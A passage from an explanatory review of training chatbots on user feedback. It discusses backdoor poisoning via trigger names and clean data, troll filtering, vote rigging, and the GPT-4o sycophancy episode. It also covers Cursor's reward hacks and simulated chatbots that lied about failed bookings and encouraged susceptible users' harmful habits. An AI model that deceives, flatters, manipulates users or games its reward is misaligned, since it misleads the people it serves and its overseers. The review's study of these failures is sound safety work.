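where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 similar clean lists raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the close match with the experiment does not confirm the explanation.

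The number lists work only if both models start from the same weights, which an ordinary user can't arrange. But the effect also appeared without shared starting weights. A model trained on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, all addressed to Michael, adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples of bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72%.

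These experiments used mainly small models, and the researchers controlled both the prompts and the answers in the poisoned data. Still, they show that a developer may check a suspicious batch of conversations by training a test model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch into the rest of the logs. Ordinary logs could well supply the kind of clean data the backdoor needs, because they contain many similar conversations without the trigger.

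### BlenderBot 3 and the search for trolls

If the data can look harmless, a developer can try judging the people who supply it. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot collected feedback. Users agreed to let Meta release their conversations for research unless they unticked a box. They could give any of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback in large batches, which left time to look for trolls, who deliberately teach the bot badly.

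*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests methods for finding hostile users. In the test, a program learned from users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Half the users were honest, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Without any defence, the program had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all the users were honest.

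The defences train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels in the rest, and treat any label that disagrees with the prediction as suspect. Removing suspect labels one at a time cut the error rate to 19%. Removing everything from users with many suspect labels cut it only to 23%, because even trolls gave some correct labels. Combining the two methods cut it to 12%, close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of which labels were false.

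Every method failed against "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize as unsafe and label them all safe. The error rate was 21% with no defence and 28% with the combined method. Ju and colleagues suspect the methods failed partly because the data contained no correct labels for such messages, which left the defence with nothing to learn from.

Feedback from real users of BlenderBot 3 was less hostile than their conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but found that much of the feedback those participants gave seemed genuine. A user may insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly. The researchers trained a model on users' ratings to predict whether a response was good. Filtering out untrustworthy users raised the model's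 accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%.

About 23,000 ratings from paid reviewers gave a test score of 88.8%, even though users had supplied 94,000. Combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid ratings, because paid reviewers also decided the right answers in the test. Even so, Meta seems to have gained more from paying for reliable ratings than from trying to detect trolls. The next version of the chatbot, which learned from both kinds of data, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

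### Trusting some users more than others

A developer can give suspicious users' feedback less weight instead of excluding them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates each rater's reliability and adjusts their influence on training. The estimates may be less precise when the data do not record who gave which rating. This is a problem for any service where people can rate anonymously or open many accounts.

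Weighting participants' influence can go wrong even when the participants are known. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) compares defences for federated training, in which participants send changes to the model instead of their data. An older defence reduced the influence of the two malicious participants to almost nothing, but did the same to one of the five honest ones for most of the training. The study's own method separated the two groups correctly, though sorting seven participants is far easier than sorting a million users.

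Developers can also use another language model to judge the data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) filtered simulated conversations this way, which helped in some settings but led to subtler bad behaviour in others.

A single trust score per user has a deeper weakness, because someone can be honest about most things and lie about one. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) argues that when such people are the majority on a topic, no method can find the truth from ratings alone. In the earlier example, the developer sees 10,000 ratings in favour of the remedy and 2,000 against. The numbers would be the same if 10,000 patients had found that it worked and 2,000 trolls were attacking it. The paper's proof has a gap, since all the raters give the same scores in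 one of its two constructed cases, so the ratings would show which case was which. But swapping the honest and hostile raters, as in the remedy example, is enough to support the claim.

The developer therefore needs outside information, such as a doctor's check of some of the answers. Ghasemi and Crowley simulated ten raters, of whom two were honest, three lied in some contexts and five approved of everything. Taking the median rating, a standard protection against outliers, worked worse than no protection. Checking about 5% of interactions against the truth was enough for the system to learn whom to trust and when, but checking less than 1% was not. For the rare illness, 5% would mean about 600 checks. This approach can test whether a remedy works, but not whether a joke is funny, because that has no right answer to check against.

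### What a filter throws away

A filter has to remove more than 80% of the attackers' ratings on the rare illness to end their majority there, even if it never removes an honest one. Suppose it removes 90% of hostile ratings and 5% of honest ones. That leaves 1,000 hostile ratings and 1,900 honest ones on the illness, so the attackers' share falls to about a third. Across the whole service, the filter removes 49,500 honest ratings along with 9,000 hostile ones.

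This loss would matter little if it fell on honest users at random. In Ghasemi and Crowley's model, distrusting an honest rater only slows learning, while trusting a hostile one causes an error that more data cannot remove. They conclude that a developer should err towards distrust. However, their model assumes that honest raters all report the same truth, apart from random noise. Real users want different things, and a filter that looks for disagreement removes the honest people who differ most from the majority, such as patients with an unusual side effect. The system then never learns from these people, which also causes a lasting error.

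Rare complaints are especially easy to lose. BlenderBot 3's users marked about one in a thousand of its messages as inappropriate, and paid reviewers thought 46% of the marked messages were good. A developer who dismissed these flags as noise would also lose the complaints about the other 54%. A true complaint can also look like an attack. If a chatbot starts recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, it may suddenly receive many angry ratings that all concern one topic and contradict earlier feedback.

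A looser filter keeps more of these complaints but also lets in more hostile ratings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that stricter detection of repeated votes interfered more with normal voters. A separate filter for suspicious votes made rigging less effective, but the best strategies still moved a model up more than six places.

Attackers can send more ratings if a filter is loose, and if it is strict they can behave honestly on most topics or spread their ratings over many accounts, which leaves little evidence about each one. Ju and colleagues' methods had about ten labels per user, but a real account may leave only one.

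Some defences don't judge users' opinions. Chatbot Arena limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and began to require logins. These measures make each hostile vote harder to cast, and they burden honest dissenters no more than anyone else. They do less to stop a large group of real people who each cast a few votes.

### From the laboratory to commercial systems

The percentages in these experiments are not forecasts for commercial chatbots, partly because the poisoned data always reached the training set. A company can remove duplicates, screen text, use only some of its user ratings, mix those with paid ratings, and test the new model before releasing it. Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and could not examine the safeguards of commercial systems.

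Training on a random 1% of ratings reduces the number of hostile ratings but not their share. About 100 hostile and 20 honest ratings would remain on the rare illness, so the attackers would still have 83%. The smaller number may defeat an attack that needs a minimum number of examples. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. That minimum applies to one kind of backdoor, and an attack using false ratings may need more or fewer examples. Paid ratings reduce the attackers' share only if some of them are about the illness. A test before release will probably miss a false claim about an obscure subject unless somebody thinks to ask about it.

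Repeated updates could help either side. Later batches of honest feedback may weaken what the attackers taught, as clean text weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but the attackers can also keep sending ratings. A developer could test its safeguards by using ordinary accounts to try to teach a test copy of the system a harmless false claim, such as that the wag exists, and checking whether the next version repeats it.

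## Why user approval is a poor measure of good behaviour

Honest ratings can outweigh those of a hostile group if there are enough of them on the same subject. But honest users can also train a system to behave badly. Many of their mistakes lean the same way, so they don't cancel out as random mistakes would, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer surer of the wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered people so much. The company had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and no attacker was involved.

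### Why honest feedback misleads

Even honest feedback misleads, for at least five reasons. People like being agreed with, they judge an answer before they see its consequences, they often can't tell whether a task succeeded, they thank an assistant for trying, and the few who leave ratings aren't representative of users as a whole.

Users' preference for agreement rewards sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference in two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got a non-sycophantic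 one. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Nobody knows who was right in those conflicts, so the agreeable chatbot may sometimes have given the better advice. The other experiment avoids most of this problem because it used disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant imagined being that person and read one answer. Those who read a sycophantic answer again rated it 9% higher than others rated the non-sycophantic one, and they were 28% less willing to make amends.

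Users also rate conversations too early for the ratings to reflect harm that appears later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using a language model to identify those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions on the user's behalf. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, often because they already regretted doing so. But where people had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they did not know it was false. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so it does not prove that they liked these conversations because of the risk.

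Some failures are invisible to the person giving the rating. One error that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to illustrate their experiment was a database command meant to delete inactive accounts. It was missing its last few words, so it would delete every account. Someone who doesn't write database code will find both versions equally convincing and may approve the faulty one before anybody runs it.

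Politeness can also make approval misleading. A person whose printer still doesn't work after half an hour of advice may thank the assistant anyway, and software that infers approval from the conversation may record a success. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, examined the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a chatbot's message. It found that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, so a heart could be as much a goodbye as a judgement of the answer.

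Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, so they are a poor guide to what someone with a tax question needs. The mix of people who rate can also change without anyone noticing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

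### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, describes the training in more detail. For each update, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on good answers by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning. The reward combined signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published principles and popular with users. The signals' relative weights helped determine how the finished model behaved.

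The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. The ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The company called all this an early assessment.

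Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The tests that OpenAI ran before releases did not include one for sycophancy. The company gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

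OpenAI began rolling out the new version on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, this version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By April 27 OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

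OpenAI's A/B tests were not an independent check on this fault. The company had trained the model to win thumbs-up ratings, and the tests measured success by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such tests whether it pleases them by being useful or by flattering them. Testing on more users would have made the results more precise, but it would not have distinguished usefulness from flattery.

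### How the weights decide the winner

OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each reward signal, so outsiders can't calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. A hypothetical example shows how changing these weights can reverse what training rewards.

Suppose that someone asks ChatGPT about putting their savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the total rewards are

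candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w > 0.3, or when w is above about 0.43. At w = 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.66. Raising w to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.65, even though users' tastes and the primary signal have not changed.

More generally, let p be the candid answer's lead on the primary signal and a the flattering answer's lead on approval. The tipping point is

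w* = p / (p + a).

Here p is 0.3 and a is 0.4. If the primary signal scored the two answers almost equally, with p at 0.05, the tipping point would fall to 0.11. So a developer can't choose a safe weight for approval without knowing how strongly the other signals penalize flattery.

Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model hardly penalized a related fault, taking over a user's judgement. A preference model learns from comparisons between answers and supplies a reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly barely changed how often the answers took over the user's judgement. If a primary signal penalized flattery as little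 as this, p would be close to zero and even a small weight on approval could be enough to favour flattery. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

The example also shows why changes that are harmless one at a time can cause a problem together. Suppose a developer adds three signals that score the answers just as approval does, each taking a weight of 0.2 from the primary signal. The candid answer still scores higher with one or two of them, but with all three, their combined weight is 0.6 and the flattering answer scores 0.74 to the candid answer's 0.62. A developer who tested each signal separately would have seen no problem. OpenAI's case was more complicated, because memory and fresher data are not reward signals and affect a model in other ways.

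### What reporters and critics added

OpenAI's account leaves out how it chose this version over others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidates for the update and kept a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

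If this is right, users' approval influenced the update twice, through the reward and through the choice of HH. The choice matters even if the rewards are sound, because a developer who makes ten versions and releases the one that brings the most people back is optimizing for return visits, even if no version was rewarded for them.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH seemed off because it was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' version makes the decision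 to release look worse.

They also differ on the cause. OpenAI described several changes that may have combined, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams found one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The thumbs signal was certainly part of the update, but outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery it caused, because they don't have the model's weights or a version of HH trained without that signal.

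The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI told users that the restored version was more balanced. According to the Times, this version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG would be one of them. GG could still have been more balanced than HH, the version that was withdrawn. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. HH was in service for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them, and OpenAI disputes how far AI causes such crises.

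User preferences had influenced GPT-4o well before HH. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report about a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. People who worked on the model told the Journal that engineers kept using the data in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

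The blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. The Journal's report concerns choices between pairs of answers, which are a different kind of data from thumbs ratings. But OpenAI's first post on the episode describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The change in April may have been a separate reward signal for these ratings, or just more weight on them.

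Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's broader criticism that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". There is good evidence for this in the sense that return visits helped OpenAI decide which version to release, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI directly rewarded the model for bringing people back, which neither newspaper reported. In its defence, OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that people return to a product because it is useful, and that it doesn't aim to maximize the time they spend there.

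People may also return because they have become dependent. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a developer can't treat heavy use as a sign that users are doing well.

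In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to lead tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, blamed the failure on the company not testing for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model. That criticism benefits from hindsight, and its strength depends on how often testers feel vaguely uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, which outsiders don't know. A sycophancy test would have helped because it could have turned a vague feeling into a result that managers could compare with the A/B figures. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

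### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

Meta published its reward weights and what happened when it changed them. Han and colleagues trained a model called P[Love] to predict whether a response would receive a Love reaction. They chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They then used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a Llama model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

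Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The changes in hearts and helpfulness are relative to the version with no weight on P[Love]. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert judgements.

| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

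The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The true size of the 9.7% gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

Training changed the model's manner most. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Both versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship support.

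The goodbyes are a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest weight began ending conversations that weren't over. In one exchange it said goodbye several times to a user who kept typing gibberish.

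P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a message that turns them down. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset those low scores. This only partly worked, as safety scores still fell in both versions trained for hearts. Han and colleagues describe gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The description is more accurate for the version with the lower weight.

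These problems arose because hearts were a poor measure of good answers, not because P[Love] predicted them badly. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Unlike the invented example, Meta's results show no sudden tipping point. A real model answers many questions, each with its own values of p and a. As the weight on approval rises, the model switches to the more pleasing answer on more and more of them. A developer who watches only the average may therefore see a gentle decline in helpfulness when the model's answers to some questions have already changed completely.

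Han and colleagues suggest combining the signals differently, so that hearts count only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they leave this for future work. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. In the invented example, requiring answers to score at least 0.7 on the primary signal would exclude the flattering answer, however much weight approval was given. The rule would fail wherever the helpfulness model also gave flattery high scores.

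### The case for user feedback

A developer that ignored its users would have to rely on its own tests and experts, which also miss things. Han and colleagues point out that expert reviewers follow written guidelines, which may not match what ordinary people need. The HH episode supports them in one respect, since OpenAI's automated tests had found nothing seriously wrong, but users identified the problem almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but public complaints made the company act.

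OpenAI learned much more from those complaints than from the thumbs ratings. Users may give a thumbs-up because an answer was accurate, kind or merely welcome, and averaging a million ratings doesn't reveal which. In a complaint, they can say what was wrong. Complaints may also come from a minority whose experience disappears in an average, which could matter more if a model learns to flatter only the users who are susceptible to flattery.

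Developers can't simply replace users with an AI judge, because the judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking a model to choose between an answer whose planted error had been repaired and one that was still wrong. The model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. User feedback should be most useful in the second case, where the model has a blind spot. However, the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the result doesn't show that real users would notice such errors.

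*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of the messages that users sent late in long conversations. But attempts to improve a model with it had mixed results, partly because the feedback was noisy.

A harder question is whether developers have any right to overrule what people like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. One user described their bond with GPT-4o as "a measure of success". Sharma and colleagues accept that people who give high ratings to conversations in which they hand over their decisions may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case correcting it would be paternalistic. But a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether the wish will last. Asking the same people a month later would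 be better evidence, though it would cost more and many would not reply.

Developers can also treat approval and disapproval differently from each other. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the answer. It would therefore make sense for developers to have people investigate complaints, and to be more cautious about rewarding a model when users praise it. This would not catch flattery that nobody complains about.

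### How developers use ratings in 2026

Developers still train models on human feedback, but now often combine it with artificial examples based on written principles. Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still played "a central role" in training models after the initial stage. "Human feedback" here includes the judgements of paid reviewers, so the statement is not evidence of how much any company relies on its users' ratings.

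OpenAI has moved both away from relying on user approval and back towards it. In August 2025 it announced that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, although it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and set a target of reaching the top of LM Arena, according to the Journal report that Low reprints. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

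PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, describes OpenAI as increasingly emphasising that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong. Cursor retrains its AI on programmers' live reactions, but these are a poor measure of code quality because a programmer may approve code whose faults appear only months later.

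## How models learn to game feedback and manipulate the people who give it

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Doing the task well usually earns one, but the reward also depends on what the developer's software records and how the user feels when reacting, and the model's behaviour can affect both. A coding assistant may learn to avoid situations where it gets a bad score, and a chatbot may learn to say things that make people rate it highly. A model can learn this without planning to, if a few of its responses happen to exploit a gap in the software or a weakness in the user.

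RL seems to encourage exploitation even when no users are involved. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four language models before and after RL training in reasoning, which included mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. All four exploited flaws in their test tasks more often after training, by 32% to 170%.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

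Composer, Cursor's coding model, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson and colleagues described its training cycle in March 2026. Software in the code editor records how programmers react to the current version. Cursor gathers these reactions over billions of tokens of use, turns them into rewards and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work. The cycle takes about five hours.

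The speed matters because RL works best when the responses it scores come from the version of the model being trained. If they come from an older version, training is more likely to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in programmers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gave no margins of error or group sizes. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so, like OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o, they are not an independent check. The results suggest that programmers were slightly happier, but not that the code was more secure or easier to maintain.

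### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer acts through tool calls, which are requests such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor at first left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. Composer therefore learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

An earlier Cursor model shows why a score of zero can be attractive. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

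0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does better to show nothing whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions distract people. After training with a more complicated reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same.

Cursor discarded broken calls, which unintentionally gave Composer a similar way to avoid the penalty for failure. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to one, other actions must become more likely. Broken calls can therefore become more common without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed the problem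 by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other hack was harder to repair. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. Cursor could not just penalize questions, because the model should ask one when a request is ambiguous. But under the original reward, asking another question was always worthwhile, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilize how often it made edits.

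Penalizing a bad tool call also works less well as tasks get longer, because one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. So for Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model on it by self-distillation, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' replies.

### When real users expose a hack

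Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between recording a reaction and calculating a reward may have a gap. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real programmers are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

Simulated users can be exploited. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study that trained agents with a language model playing the user, warns that an agent can raise its reward without improving by learning phrasings that draw extra hints out of the simulator. In the study's tests, this weakness appeared only when a different model replaced the original simulator. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its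 environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

However, Composer's hacks only weakly support the argument. Cursor found the excess of questions by watching how often the model edited code, and it does not say that programmers' complaints exposed either hack. Developers can monitor a simulation in the same way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, during which the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the terminal. The company noticed these habits and added rewards to correct them. Jackson and colleagues also say, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward truly captures what users want, but a hack is a case in which it doesn't.

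Users can expose a hack only if they notice the harm and dislike it, and they often don't notice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people took advice from a version of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful.

Users may also like the result. The Meta chatbot that said goodbye too often also received the most heart reactions, probably because of its cheerful tone, and Han and colleagues found the fault by reading conversations. Cursor's argument is relatively strong for programmers because broken code annoys them quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback misses faults that appear later.

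### Lying about bookings and encouraging addicts

In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when its users either can't see the harm it does or welcome it. They built four simulated settings, with nearly 130,000 different opening situations in total.

In therapy talk, people describe a problem such as gambling or drug use, and susceptible users give high ratings to a chatbot that approves of what they are tempted to do. In political questions, the chatbot can infer people's views from how they ask, and they like it to agree with them. In action advice, people wonder whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. In booking assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the tool returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's messages, not the failed attempt.

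The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In most settings, the same model also played the users and rated answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations, treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these ratings and used the updated model for the next round of conversations.

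The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use. It once told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work to sell was like "a temporary loan". It agreed with political views, however extreme, and left out the risks when people asked about dangerous activities.

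The booking assistant learned three ways to avoid the low ratings users gave when it admitted a failure. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had never tried to book, or tried to discourage the user from going, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather. It learned to lie without being trained on examples of lying, because users gave better ratings when they did not hear about the error.

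Some of these settings favoured bad behaviour. In action advice, a simulated user who took the risk had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Real booking tools also fail less often than the simulated ones. The experiments show that ratings can teach a model to deceive people, but not how often this happens in real products.

### Targeting 2% of users

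In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into a susceptible group and a group that preferred sound advice. The chatbot had notes describing susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

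A small calculation shows why being rare doesn't protect susceptible users. Let g be their share of all users, and suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. A model that can't tell the groups apart would gain on average

3g − 3(1 − g) = 6g − 3

by encouraging everyone, which is positive only if more than half of users are susceptible. A model that can tell them apart encourages only the susceptible ones and gains 3g, which is positive however small g is.

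Selecting conversations with extreme ratings also helped the model learn from a small group of susceptible users. If they made up 2% of users, about three of the 160 conversations in a round would involve them. If all three got top ratings, they would make up three of the ten positive examples.

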